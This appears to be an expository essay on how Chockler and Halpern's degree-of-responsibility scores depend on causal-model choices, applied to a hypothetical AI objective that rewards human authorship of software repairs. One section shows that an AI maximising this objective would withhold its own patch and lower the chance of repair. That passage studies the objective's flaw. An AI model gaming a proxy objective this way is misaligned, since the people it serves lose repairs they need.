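# How degree-of-responsibility scores depend on the causal model, and what this means for an AI told to leave outcomes to humans

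## What a responsibility score is and how it is computed

A degree-of-responsibility score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far one event brought about another. Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed it in *Responsibility and Blame* to refine the yes-or-no question of whether one thing caused another, and researchers have since used it to check hardware designs. The score is computed from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Two people who agree on every fact of a case can write different models and get different scores.

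Suppose a human developer and an AI system each write a patch for the same software fault. Both patches go in and the software works again, though either would have been enough. One could argue that the human was half responsible for the repair, or not responsible at all, since the AI's patch would have fixed the fault anyway. This matters for an AI whose goal is that good outcomes come about through humans, because it has to put a number on the human's part before it decides whether to write its own patch. That raises the question of whether there is a single correct number or a different one for each causal model.

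### The repair as a causal model

A structural causal model of the repair needs three variables. H is 1 if the human supplies a working patch and 0 otherwise, A is the same for the AI, and O is 1 if the fault goes away. One equation ties them together:

O = H OR A

H, A and O are endogenous variables, which means the model determines their values and we can change them in a what-if test. The exogenous variable U, which the model takes as given, represents whatever makes the human and the AI act, such as working hours, access rights or the wording of a prompt. Here U can be a pair (i, j), with the equations H = i and A = j. A particular value of U is called a context. In the context (1, 1), both act, so H = 1, A = 1 and O = 1. In (1, 0), only the human acts.

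The equals sign works in one direction. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an overview for legal readers, compares it to an assignment statement in a programming language. The values of H and A determine O, but if someone removes the fault another way, such as by reinstalling last month's release, H and A do not change. Interventions rely on this asymmetry. To set A to 0, written [A ← 0], one replaces the equation for A with A = 0, keeps every other equation and solves again. The equations are deterministic, so a modeller who is unsure what will happen assigns probabilities to the contexts. The models also contain no feedback loops, so each context has exactly one solution.

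The oldest test of causation is whether changing the event changes the outcome. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it goes back at least to Hume. It fails in the patch example. In the context (1, 1), [H ← 0] leaves O at 1 because the AI's patch is still there, and [A ← 0] leaves O at 1 because the human's patch is still there. By this test, neither patch caused the repair, even though there was no other cause.

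In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl get around this by running the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a hypothetical setting of other endogenous variables. Under the contingency that the AI wrote no patch, the repair does depend on the human. In their own example, which has the same structure, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would burn the whole forest down.

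### When an event counts as a cause

If the definition allowed every contingency, almost any event could be made to look like a cause, so most of the definition restricts which contingencies count. We write φ for the outcome and (M, u) ⊨ ψ for "ψ is true in model M and context u". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the event and the outcome really happened.
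- AC2: One can split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and find other values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that (a) and (b) both hold.
  - AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. With W at its contingency values, changing X makes the outcome go away.
  - AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had. With X left as it was, the outcome survives the contingency, or any part of it, even if one also pins some of the variables in Z to their actual values.
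- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller set of events passes AC1 and AC2.

For the human's patch, X = x is H = 1 and φ is O = 1. AC1 holds because the human supplied a patch and the fault went away. For AC2, W contains only A, which is set to 0. AC2(a) holds because the fault remains when H = 0 and A = 0. AC2(b) holds because the fault goes away when H = 1, whether A stays at 0 or returns to 1. AC3 holds trivially because H = 1 is a single event. So H = 1 is an actual cause of the repair, and by the same steps, so is A = 1.

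AC2(b) rules out supposed causes that pass AC2(a) only because of the contingency. If we add a variable T for a user who posts a complaint about the fault that nobody reads, O does not depend on T. When we set T, H and A all to 0, the fault remains, so T = 1 passes AC2(a), although the complaint did nothing and the outcome changed only because H and A were set to 0. AC2(b) requires us to set T back to 1 while keeping H and A at 0. The fault still remains, so T = 1 fails AC2(b) and does not count as a cause. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. In Halpern and Pearl's example, lighting a match and sneezing should not count as the cause of a fire when lighting the match was enough.

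In the definition, Z represents the active causal process, the chain of variables through which X affects the outcome, and W contains the variables outside that chain. Only endogenous variables can be causes. If the manager who gave the AI access to the code appears in the model only as part of U, the manager's decision cannot be a cause of the repair in that model.

### From cause to degree

Being an actual cause is all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. To distinguish these cases, Chockler and Halpern count how many other votes would have to change before a single vote decided the outcome.

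The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ, written dr((M, u), X = x, φ), is 0 if X = x is not an actual cause of φ. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that have to take a value different from their actual one, over all the ways of satisfying AC2. An event with k = 0 is pivotal: changing it alone would have changed the outcome, and its score is 1.

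In the 6–5 election, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so k = 0 and each scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch, making the count 6–5, before one more switch can change the result, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In general, with n voters (n odd), the winner needs m = (n + 1)/2 votes. A winner with v votes can lose v − m of them and still win, so each supporter scores 1/(v − m + 1). Among eleven voters, that gives 1/2 for a 7–4 win and 1/3 for 8–3. In Chockler and Halpern's larger example, a win by 1001 to 0, every voter scores 1/501. People who voted for the loser score 0 in every case.

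The patches work like a very small election in which one vote is enough. The human's patch is not pivotal, since the AI's stands behind it, but one change (A from 1 to 0) makes it so. Hence k = 1 and the human's patch scores 1/2, as does the AI's. Changing the context or the equation gives other values:

| Situation | Score of the human's patch | Score of the AI's patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch suffices, both act | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
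| Either patch suffices, only the human acts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either patch suffices, only the AI acts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The repair needs both patches, both act | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row shows that the scores are not shares of a fixed total. If the repair needs both patches, each is pivotal and gets a score of 1. The voters' scores add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 one. "The human has degree 1" therefore doesn't mean that the human did all of it, because the AI may also have degree 1.

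The score is assigned to the event H = 1 in a given model and context, and "the human's score" is shorthand for that. If the same developer had also reviewed the AI's patch, the review would be a second event with its own score, and the definition has no rule for combining the two into a score for the developer.

The score also does not measure merit. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and possible alternative actions "by design", and refer readers elsewhere for moral questions. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires considering what else he could have done. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has degree of responsibility 1 for the death. His degree of blame, a separate measure that takes into account what the agent believed, may be 0. Similarly,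 a developer who meant to sabotage the software but fixed it by accident gets the same responsibility score as a conscientious developer who made the same fix.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been the better name, and they seem right. The sole voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election all score 1, though the winning voters in the larger election may well feel that responsibility is more spread out. The score also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. In one of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage and another dumps 100 pounds on a porch that can bear 999, and the porch collapses. They give each person 1/2 and remark that the heavier load seems to deserve more. By their own definition both people should get 1, since removing either load would leave the porch standing. Their objection still holds after this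 correction, because the two loads get the same score whatever they weigh, as long as removing either one would prevent the collapse.

The score captures redundancy well. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes its use in model checking, where a program tests whether a design meets a specification. Suppose the specification requires an answer to every request, and the system answers one request three times. Deleting any single answer does no harm, so none of the three would seem to matter under a plain but-for test. Each gets a responsibility score of 1/3. For an engineer, a component with a score of 1 is a single point of failure, and a low score is good because it means there are spares. Someone who wants humans to be responsible for good outcomes would instead want the humans' scores to be high.

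Computing the score exactly means searching for the smallest contingency that works. Chockler and Halpern prove that even when every variable is a yes or no, this requires repeated use of a solver for NP problems (puzzles whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find). When variables can take more than two values, the problem belongs to an even harder class. According to Chockler, the full computation is infeasible for all but very small systems, but setting a threshold on the score, to look only for the most influential causes, makes it manageable. The exact score is easy to compute for an example with two patches, but would be hard to compute for a real software project with thousands of variables.

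### Three definitions of cause under one score

The score depends on which definition of cause is used to compute it, and the Halpern-Pearl definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. The wording of conditions AC1 and AC3 is the same in all three, and only AC2 changes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares the three versions.

AC2(b) is weaker in the 2001 version. It requires the outcome to survive the whole contingency, but not every part of it. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a problem with this, which they showed with an example. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, the first man's loading is a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in a contingency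 where the second man fires and the third does nothing.

The same structure fits the patches. Suppose that the human's patch does nothing until somebody releases it (R = 1), while the AI's goes live at once, so that O = (H AND R) OR A. The human writes a patch, nobody releases it, and the AI's patch fixes the fault. If R is set to 1 and A to 0, the repair depends on the human's patch. Both changes are needed, so the 2001 version gives a score of 1/3 to a patch that never ran. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to hold when only some of the changes are made. If A is set to 0 and R stays at its actual value of 0, the fault remains even though the human's patch is written. AC2(b) therefore fails and the score is 0, which is surely the better answer. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper uses the weaker 2001 condition, and Chockler restates the score with the stronger 2005 one.

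Her restatement also defines k differently. In 2004, k was the number of variables in W whose values change. In 2016, it is the size of W, which includes variables that the test holds at their actual values. The two counts agree for two patches that go in side by side, but they differ for an AI that waits and writes a patch only if the human fails to. When the human succeeds, the AI's variable is 0, and the test has to hold it at 0 to show that the repair depends on the human. W then contains one variable, but its value doesn't change, so the human's patch scores 1 under the 2004 definition and 1/2 under the 2016 one.

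Halpern's 2015 version is the most drastic. It permits no contingency that departs from what actually happened. One may freeze variables at their actual values and do nothing else, which turns the first half of AC2 into

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, with w the actual values of W,

and makes AC2(b) superfluous, since it then follows automatically. The result is simpler, easier to compute and free of several old counterexamples. But look at what it does to the patches. With A frozen at 1, setting H to 0 changes nothing, so H = 1 is not a cause of the repair. Neither is A = 1. The cause is the pair, H = 1 and A = 1 together, and each patch is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. Plug this into the 2004 formula as it stands, with its 0 for anything that is not a cause, and both scores fall from 1/2 to 0.

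One can fix this by giving credit to parts of causes and letting k also count the other members of the smallest joint cause. The patches' scores then return to 1/2, and each voter's score returns to 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where any six voters together form a cause. The problem is therefore not serious, but it shows that the score depends on a choice of definition even in a very simple example.

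Halpern proves that a but-for cause, such as a pivotal action, is a cause under all three versions of the definition. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. The versions disagree about actions that have some kind of backup or substitute. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

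### An objective that rewards human authorship

Now suppose that someone wants an AI to value a good outcome only so far as humans brought it about. With the tools above, the natural way to write this down is

J = E[ dr((M, u), H = 1, O = 1) ]

where the expectation runs over the contexts that the AI thinks its behaviour may lead to, and the score counts as 0 whenever the fault remains or the human supplied no working patch. This is the human-authorship objective: the expected degree of responsibility of the human's action for the good outcome. Nobody seems to have published an AI objective built on this score. It is a construction, made by putting an existing measure inside an expectation, and its faults are not Chockler and Halpern's.

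Suppose the human produces a working patch with probability p, whatever the AI does. If the AI always writes its own patch, the fault is always repaired. The human scores 1/2 when the human's patch works and 0 when it doesn't, so the human's expected score is J = p/2. If the AI never writes a patch, the human's patch is pivotal whenever it works, so the human then scores 1 and J = p. With p = 0.6, J is 0.3 under the first policy and 0.6 under the second. An AI choosing between these policies to maximize J would never write a patch, which lowers the chance of a repair from 100% to 60%. An AI that cared only about the repair would write the patch every time.

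One reason to accept that drawback is that an objective defined only on outcomes does not depend on who acts, so an AI that is better than people at most things has no reason to leave them anything to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the assistant to a parent, who does better to help a child make decisions that matter than to set the best result in advance. Its method trains the assistant to maximise the influence of the human's actions, without determining who caused a particular success, and was tested in a grid of obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

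*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) comes closest among recent proposals. Its AI pursues a fair aggregate of human power across people and over time, where power means the capability to bring about whatever conditions a person might want. Power in this sense differs from authorship. A developer who could easily have written a patch, but found that the AI had already written it, keeps all the power and has a responsibility score of 0. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) does address responsibility, using structural causal models to divide blameworthiness between a human and an AI, but it does this for unwanted outcomes, and no AI in it tries to maximise anyone's share.

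Halpern and Pearl describe actual causation as a retrospective notion, concerned with what caused what given everything relevant about a case. They say the answer holds only relative to a model, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug" because it moves the argument to which model represents the case better. That is reasonable in a courtroom, where the two sides can argue about the model after the accident. The human-authorship objective uses the same retrospective score before the AI acts. The formula for J includes the model M, so someone has to settle M beforehand, and adding a single variable to M can change the score.

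## Which variables the model contains

The usual example of how an extra variable can change a verdict comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. People tend to agree that Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

The smallest model has one variable for each throw (ST and BT) and one for the bottle (BS), with the equation BS = ST OR BT. This is the patch model with different labels, so Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. They would get the same scores if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment.

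### Whose patch went in first

Chockler and Halpern compare this with a model that has two more variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = BT AND NOT SH

BS = SH OR BH

In the actual situation, BH is 0 and every other variable is 1. Suzy's score is now 1, because the test allows BH to stay at its actual value. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole. No other variable has to change for the outcome to depend on Suzy's throw, so k = 0.

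Billy's score falls to 0. The outcome depends on his throw only if Suzy doesn't throw, so we set ST to 0. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when we reset variables on Billy's path to their actual values, and it doesn't shatter when we reset BH to 0. Making BH part of the contingency also fails, because his throw then no longer affects the bottle.

The same thing happens with the patches. Suppose the human's patch went into the code a minute before the AI's. Let HM be 1 if the human's patch goes in while the fault is still there, and let AM be 1 if the AI's does. Then HM = H, AM = A AND NOT HM, and O = HM OR AM. The human's patch scores 1 and the AI's scores 0. If the AI's patch had gone in first, it would score 1 and the human's would score 0. The model with only H, A and O gives each patch 1/2 in either case.

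Experiments on H, A and O cannot show which model is right. If we substitute the equations for HM and AM into the one for O, we get O = H OR (A AND NOT H), which is true in exactly the same cases as H OR A. The context fixes H and A in both models, and setting O by hand affects neither of them, so the models agree about every intervention that involves only H, A and O. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) calls the larger model a conservative extension of the smaller one, and proves that such models agree on every causal formula that mentions only the shared variables. An engineer who reran the episode with either patch missing, or both, and checked whether the fault went away could not tell which model was right.

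The scores differ because AC2 also covers the new variables. Extra variables allow more contingencies, and the outcome may depend on an action more directly under one of these than it did before. This raised the human's score. Extra variables also mean that more variables can be reset to their actual values under AC2(b), which lowered the AI's score.

Chockler's 2016 way of counting k removes the human's gain. Holding AM at 0 adds 1 to k, so the human's patch scores 1/2 in both models. The score for the AI's patch still falls from 1/2 to 0.

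One objection to HM and AM is that they build the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl discuss a clear case of this, an outcome variable with separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock". They say it "borders on cheating", since one has to know who caused the shattering to assign the value. They defend variables like SH and BH with a model that has time steps. At each step, a rock hits the bottle if someone throws and the bottle is still whole, and the bottle is in pieces if it was in pieces before or a rock hits it now. These rules are the same at every step and mention neither child. Given that Suzy threw first, her throw still counts as a cause and Billy's does not, and the formula again gives 1 and 0. For the patches, the timestamps in the merge log would be enough to establish the order.

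The order matters less if the outcome is that the software still works a week later. By then both patches are in the code, and either alone would prevent the fault. The equation for that outcome is HM OR A, so each patch again scores 1/2. One therefore has to decide whether the good outcome is the moment of repair or the lasting absence of the fault before using the merge log.

### Which settings are allowable

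Suzy's score of 1 relies on a strange scenario in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock fails to hit even though his aim is perfect. To deal with such cases, Halpern and Pearl let the modeller list the allowable settings of the endogenous variables, and contingencies outside the list don't count. Chockler and Halpern apply this to Suzy. If the setting ST = 0, BT = 1, BH = 0 is not allowable, the outcome depends on her throw only if we remove Billy's. That is one change, so her score returns to 1/2.

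This also affects expected scores. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws: the bottle is already broken, both rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy hasn't thrown. Her scores in these are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, which average 5/8. If Billy's miss is not allowable, her score for hitting first drops to 1/2 and the average falls to 1/2. The human-authorship objective J is also an average of scores, so it would change in the same way.

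In the patch example, the corresponding setting is one where the AI has a working patch and the fault is still there, but the patch doesn't go in. This seems less far-fetched than a perfect throw that misses, since a reviewer might reject the patch or the build might fail. A team that sees this every month would probably keep the setting, giving the human a score of 1, while a team that has never seen it might exclude the setting, giving the human 1/2 for the same work.

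Excluding the setting also raises a problem about Billy, because AC2(b) used it to show that his throw was not a cause. Chockler and Halpern restrict only the contingency itself, so AC2(b) can still reset BH to 0, and Billy's score stays at 0. Halpern and Pearl write that both halves of AC2 should keep to allowable settings. Taken literally, this removes the check that ruled Billy out, so his score and the score for the AI's patch would both go back to 1/2.

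The score changes even more in another of Halpern and Pearl's examples. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If a single variable stands for the track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival and scores 0. If each track has its own variable, we can hold the left track at "no train" and undo the flip. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive. The left track really was empty, so holding it that way changes no variable's actual value, and flipping the switch scores 1. Halpern and Pearl think the verdict should change, because two variables describe two tracks that can fail separately. A modeller who doesn't want to consider such failures can exclude the settings where they occur.

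### What counts as background

The modeller also has to decide which variables are endogenous and which are exogenous. Suppose the AI is a repair tool that runs every night, and the team treats its patch as part of the environment. Then A is exogenous with value 1, so no contingency can remove the AI's patch. Setting H to 0 leaves the fault repaired, so the human's patch is not a cause, and its score falls from 1/2 to 0.

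If the repair needs both patches, the human's patch is pivotal and scores 1 whether A is endogenous or exogenous. More generally, if nothing else in the model influences an action, treating that action as background only removes contingencies. This can lower the scores of other actions but can't raise them, and actions that were pivotal stay pivotal.

Halpern and Pearl give an example with the same structure. A fielder catches a ball that was heading for a solid wall with a window behind it, and the question is whether the catch kept the window from breaking. If the wall is an endogenous variable, the catch is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we take the wall for granted, the window was never in danger and the catch scores 0. Halpern and Pearl quote the philosopher David Lewis, who felt drawn to both answers and thought a theory should allow both.

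Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Jack and Jill live in a district that the Republican candidate wins by an overwhelming margin, and neither of them votes. Jill would normally vote Democrat but is disgusted by the process. Jack would normally vote Republican but thinks his vote won't matter. If the model lets each of them abstain or vote for either party, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough Republican voters had switched, one more Democratic vote would have changed the result. If the model instead treats their preferences as exogenous, the only open question is whether they vote. Jack could then only have added a Republican vote, so his abstention is no longer a cause, but Jill's still is.

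Halpern finds this fairly reasonable. When analysts explain a close vote in Congress, they point to the swing voters rather than members whose support was never in doubt. But he also calls it "somewhat draconian", because a preference has to be either wholly fixed or wholly open. The 11–0 election from the previous section, where each voter scores 1/6, shows how abrupt the effect can be. If we treat five of the eleven as loyalists whose votes are background, the other six still score 1/6, since five of them can switch and leave the sixth with the deciding vote. If we treat a sixth voter as a loyalist too, the candidate has a majority whatever the other five do, and their scores drop to 0. Halpern prefers to rank situations by how normal they are, which allows for degrees.

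Treating the AI's patch as background doesn't always lower the human's score, because the merge variables can cancel the effect. Even if A is exogenous, the test can hold AM at 0 as long as the model includes AM, which returns the human's score to 1. The table gives the scores for a case where either patch suffices, both parties write one, and the human's is merged first. "Blocked" means that the fault is still there and the AI's patch exists but isn't merged.

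| Model | Human's patch | AI's patch |
|---|---|---|
| H, A and O | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H, A, O, HM and AM | 1 | 0 |
| H, A, O, HM and AM; blocked AI patch not allowable | 1/2 | 0 |
| H and O; A is background | 0 | none |
| H, O, HM and AM; A is background | 1 | none |
| H, O, HM and AM; A is background; blocked AI patch not allowable | 0 | none |

I think the purpose of the model settles whether A is background, because an AI that is deciding whether to write a patch can hardly treat its own patch as given. But the AI's patch may not be the only backup. Suppose the system would automatically have gone back to last month's release if neither patch had worked. The AI's decision doesn't settle whether this rollback is background or an endogenous variable, and the choice changes the scores. If the rollback is endogenous, we have to remove two backups before the repair depends on the human, so the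 human's patch scores 1/3 in the simple model, and so does the AI's. If the rollback is background, both score 0.

### Events that have no variable

An event can't get a score if the model has no variable for it. This is often what we want. For example, oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but most models reasonably leave it out. Halpern and Pearl remark that one might want to include it when analysing fires on Mount Everest.

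Omissions make the problem harder. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to give him his medicine, so Billy is still sick the next day. If the model has a variable only for the assigned doctor, that doctor's omission is the cause, but if it has a variable for every doctor, all 100 omissions are causes. Any one of the doctors could have cured Billy by giving him the medicine, so every omission is pivotal and scores 1, including those of the 99 doctors who weren't assigned to him.

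Halpern and Pearl discuss an example in which Billy promises to water Suzy's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either. Halpern and Pearl suggest leaving Putin out of the model or making the setting in which he waters the plant not allowable, and they expect that most people would never think of including him. But if Suzy's sister Maggie had a key and came by to check on things, it seems fair to include her, even though watering the plant wasn't her job. Halpern and Pearl say the modeller has to defend such choices.

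The same problem arises with good outcomes. Suppose a tester reported the software fault, and nobody would have written a patch without the report. The tester gets no credit in the model with H, A and O, because it has no variable for the report. If we add a variable T for the report, with H and A both 0 whenever T is 0, the tester's report is pivotal and scores 1. The developer's patch still scores 1/2. An objective based only on H's score would value this repair at 1/2, even though the repair would not have happened without a human's report.

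Adding a variable for a danger that never arose can also turn an event into a cause. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a factory machine cuts off Fred's finger, a hospital sews it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. The accident is clearly not a cause of the finger's working. If we add a variable for Larry, a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off the finger and throw it away, the accident becomes a cause with a score of 1/2. Larry wasn't there, but if he had been, the accident would have saved the finger by getting Fred to the hospital first. Similarly, when the AI's patch is treated as background, adding a vandal who might have deleted it raises the human's score from 0 to 1/2, although no vandal existed. Halpern and Pearl exclude fanciful settings as not allowable, but this again leaves the modeller to decide which settings are fanciful.

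### Missing facts and free choices

Some of these disagreements come from missing information. If two people disagree about whether the human's patch scores 1 or 0 for the moment of repair, they can check the merge log. Halpern and Pearl's general rule is that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, the model must include a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. In a murder trial, this variable might be the side of the body the bullet entered.

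Halpern and Pearl discuss a case in which a sergeant and a major both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. In the simplest model, the corporal obeys the major if the major gives an order and the sergeant otherwise. Both orders are causes. Under the degree-of-responsibility formula, the major's order scores 1, since an order to retreat would have changed what the corporal did. The sergeant's order scores 1/2, since the major would have to be silent before a different order from the sergeant could change what the corporal did. If we add a variable for whether the sergeant's order gets through to the corporal, the sergeant's score falls to 0. Halpern and Pearl say the story is ambiguous about how the corporal decides whom to obey, and that each model describes a different way of deciding. They deny that this is tinkering with the model to get the answer one wants.

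We can also handle a missing fact with probabilities. Suppose the merge log is missing, and the chance that the human's patch went in first is q. The human's expected score is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which equals the simple model's 1/2 only when q is 1/2. If the log turns up later, the score becomes 1 if the human's patch went in first and 0 if it didn't.

We could not determine from any log whether the AI's patch is background. Two people can know every line of code, every timestamp and what would have happened without either patch, and still disagree about whether to consider a world without the AI's patch. The fielder case is similar, since nobody doubts that the wall is there. One could assign a probability of 1/2 to each model and average the scores, but no evidence would change that probability.

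Some cases fall in between. Halpern discusses one that he got from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, which we can adapt to the patches. Suppose a setting S decides which patch runs, the human's if S is 0 and the AI's if S is 1. Both patches exist and S is 1, so the AI's patch fixes the fault. The equation is

O = (H AND NOT S) OR (A AND S)

Under the contingency S = 0, the repair depends on the human's patch, so a patch that never ran scores 1/2. Halpern solves this by adding one variable for the human's patch running and another for the AI's patch running, which lowers the human's score to 0. But he also shows that an equivalent equation fits a less natural story in which the AI's patch acts as the switch. With variables suited to that story, the human's patch is still a cause and scores 1/2. All three models give the same results for every intervention on H, A, S and O.

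Halpern concedes that the added variables may not correspond to anything in the physical system. They help the modeller structure the story. He also says that anyone who adds a variable is committed to being able to intervene on it, for example by breaking the connection that one of the routes uses. If an engineer could make such an intervention, the choice between the models is partly a factual question; otherwise, it is hard to see what fact could decide it.

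Halpern and Pearl admit that they have no general theory of how to choose variables. They write that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one", and they apply this both to dividing variables into endogenous and exogenous and to choosing the allowable settings. They add that the choice depends partly on what the model is for.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, reply that the subjectivity is limited. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations describe what would happen under interventions, which is in principle objective. Only the judgement about which event actually caused which is partly subjective, whereas philosophers usually treat actual causation as objective. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds that the choice of variables essentially fixes the "language" of the discussion, and that if the variables are well chosen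 and we understand the system, it should at least be clear what the equations are. Rules for choosing variables well might narrow the options further.

This reply works for the equations but not for the score. Every model in the table above has correct equations for the same repair, yet the human's patch scores 0 in some, 1/2 in others and 1 in the rest. An AI with the human-authorship objective could confirm all of these equations by experiment and still not know which score to give the human's patch.

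## How finely agents, actions and options are divided

Two people who agree on who took part in a repair may still model the AI differently, one as a single system and the other as nine sub-agents. They may also differ on whether a supervisor has two options or three. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that such granularity can change which events count as causes. The degree of responsibility is even more sensitive to granularity because k is a number of variables, so using more variables for the same piece of the world may change the score.

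### Dividing the AI into parts

Suppose the AI in the patch example consists of n sub-agents, and each of them writes a working patch:

O = H OR A1 OR A2 OR … OR An

The repair depends on the human's patch only if all n of these patches are removed, so k = n and the human's patch scores 1/(n + 1). The score is 1/2 for n = 1 and 1/10 for n = 9, although the human did the same work in both cases. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, would also give the human 1/(n + 1).

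Now suppose the n parts are steps, such as finding the fault, writing the patch and testing it, and the AI's patch works only if every step succeeds:

O = H OR (A1 AND A2 AND … AND An)

Removing any one step disables the AI's patch, so k = 1. The human's patch scores 1/2 however many steps there are.

An upstream variable can undo the effect of redundant parts on the scores. Let S be 1 if the AI system is switched on, and let every sub-agent write its patch exactly when S is 1. Setting S to 0 removes all n patches with one change, so the human's patch scores 1/2 again. With nine sub-agents, each sub-agent's score also rises from 1/10 to 1/3, because two changes, setting S and H to 0, make the repair depend on whether that sub-agent supplies a patch.

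| Number of AI parts | Any one part is enough | All parts have to work | Any one part is enough, and one switch controls them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding a variable for a step after the sub-agents can raise the human's score just as adding a switch does. Suppose a coding tool generates nine working patches and then selects one to submit. If the model has variables only for the nine patches, the human scores 1/10. If it also has a variable for the selection, we can block all nine patches by blocking the selection, and the human scores 1/2.

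An engineer can test whether a switch controls all nine sub-agents by turning it off. But a model without the switch variable S isn't wrong, since it may treat the switch as a background condition.

If the model also has merge variables and the human's patch went in first, the human scores 1 even when the AI is split into n parts. Under Chockler's 2016 way of counting, however, holding the AI's n merge variables fixed lowers the human's score to 1/(n + 1).

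One could try to correct for splitting with weights. Chockler and Halpern suggest these for their example of the overloaded porch. If wt(X) is the weight of X and wt(W) is the smallest total weight of a set W that satisfies AC2, the score becomes

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X))

With a weight of 1 for the human and 1/n for each AI part, n redundant parts weigh 1 in total, and the human scores 1/2, as before the split. But if the parts are steps that must all succeed, removing one step removes a weight of only 1/n. The human then scores 1/(1/n + 1) = n/(n + 1), which is 9/10 for nine steps. The weights therefore keep the score at 1/2 when the AI is split into redundant parts, but raise it when the AI is split into steps, which didn't change the unweighted score. A modeller could choose different weights for the two cases, but would first have to decide what the human's score should be.

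### One human and ten AI reviewers

Suppose one human and ten AI reviewers vote on whether to release the patched software. The release needs six approvals, and all eleven approve. If each reviewer has a separate variable, the model has the same structure as the 11–0 election, and each reviewer scores 1/6.

If the ten AI reviewers are copies of the same model, we might represent them by a single variable worth ten votes. This bloc's vote then decides whether the release goes ahead, whatever the human does, so the bloc scores 1 and the human scores 0.

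One might expect blocs of intermediate size to give the human a score between 0 and 1/6, but they don't:

| How we group the ten AI votes | Human's score | Score of each AI voter or bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate votes | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Five blocs of two | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two blocs of five | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One bloc of ten | 0 | 1 |

The human's vote can decide the outcome only if exactly five AI reviewers approve. With two blocs of five, changing one bloc's vote produces five approvals, so k = 1. With blocs of two, the number of AI approvals is always even, so the human's vote can never decide the outcome. I don't think anyone would say a human reviewer matters more when the AI reviewers vote in blocs of five than in blocs of two or ten, except in the narrow sense of being able to break a tie.

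We can keep all ten votes instead of merging them, and add a variable for the reason they agree. Let M be 1 if the underlying AI model classifies the release as acceptable, and let each AI vote V1, …, V10 equal M. The human's score now depends on which version of AC2 we use.

Under the 2001 version, we can put M and five of the votes, V1 to V5, into W. We set M to 0 and hold these five votes at their actual value of 1. The other five follow M and become 0.

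- AC2(a) holds. If the human rejects the release, it has only five approvals and fails.
- AC2(b) holds in its 2001 form. If the human approves, the release has six approvals and goes ahead. Resetting any of V6 to V10 to their actual value of 1 only adds approvals.

M is the only variable in W whose value has changed, so k = 1 and the human scores 1/2.

The 2005 version also requires the outcome to still occur when any part of the contingency is applied. If we set M to 0 without holding V1 to V5, all ten AI votes become 0, leaving only the human's approval, and the release fails. This contingency therefore fails AC2(b), as does any other that sets M to 0, because we can always apply that change alone. The only way left is to change five AI votes directly, which gives k = 5 and a score of 1/6.

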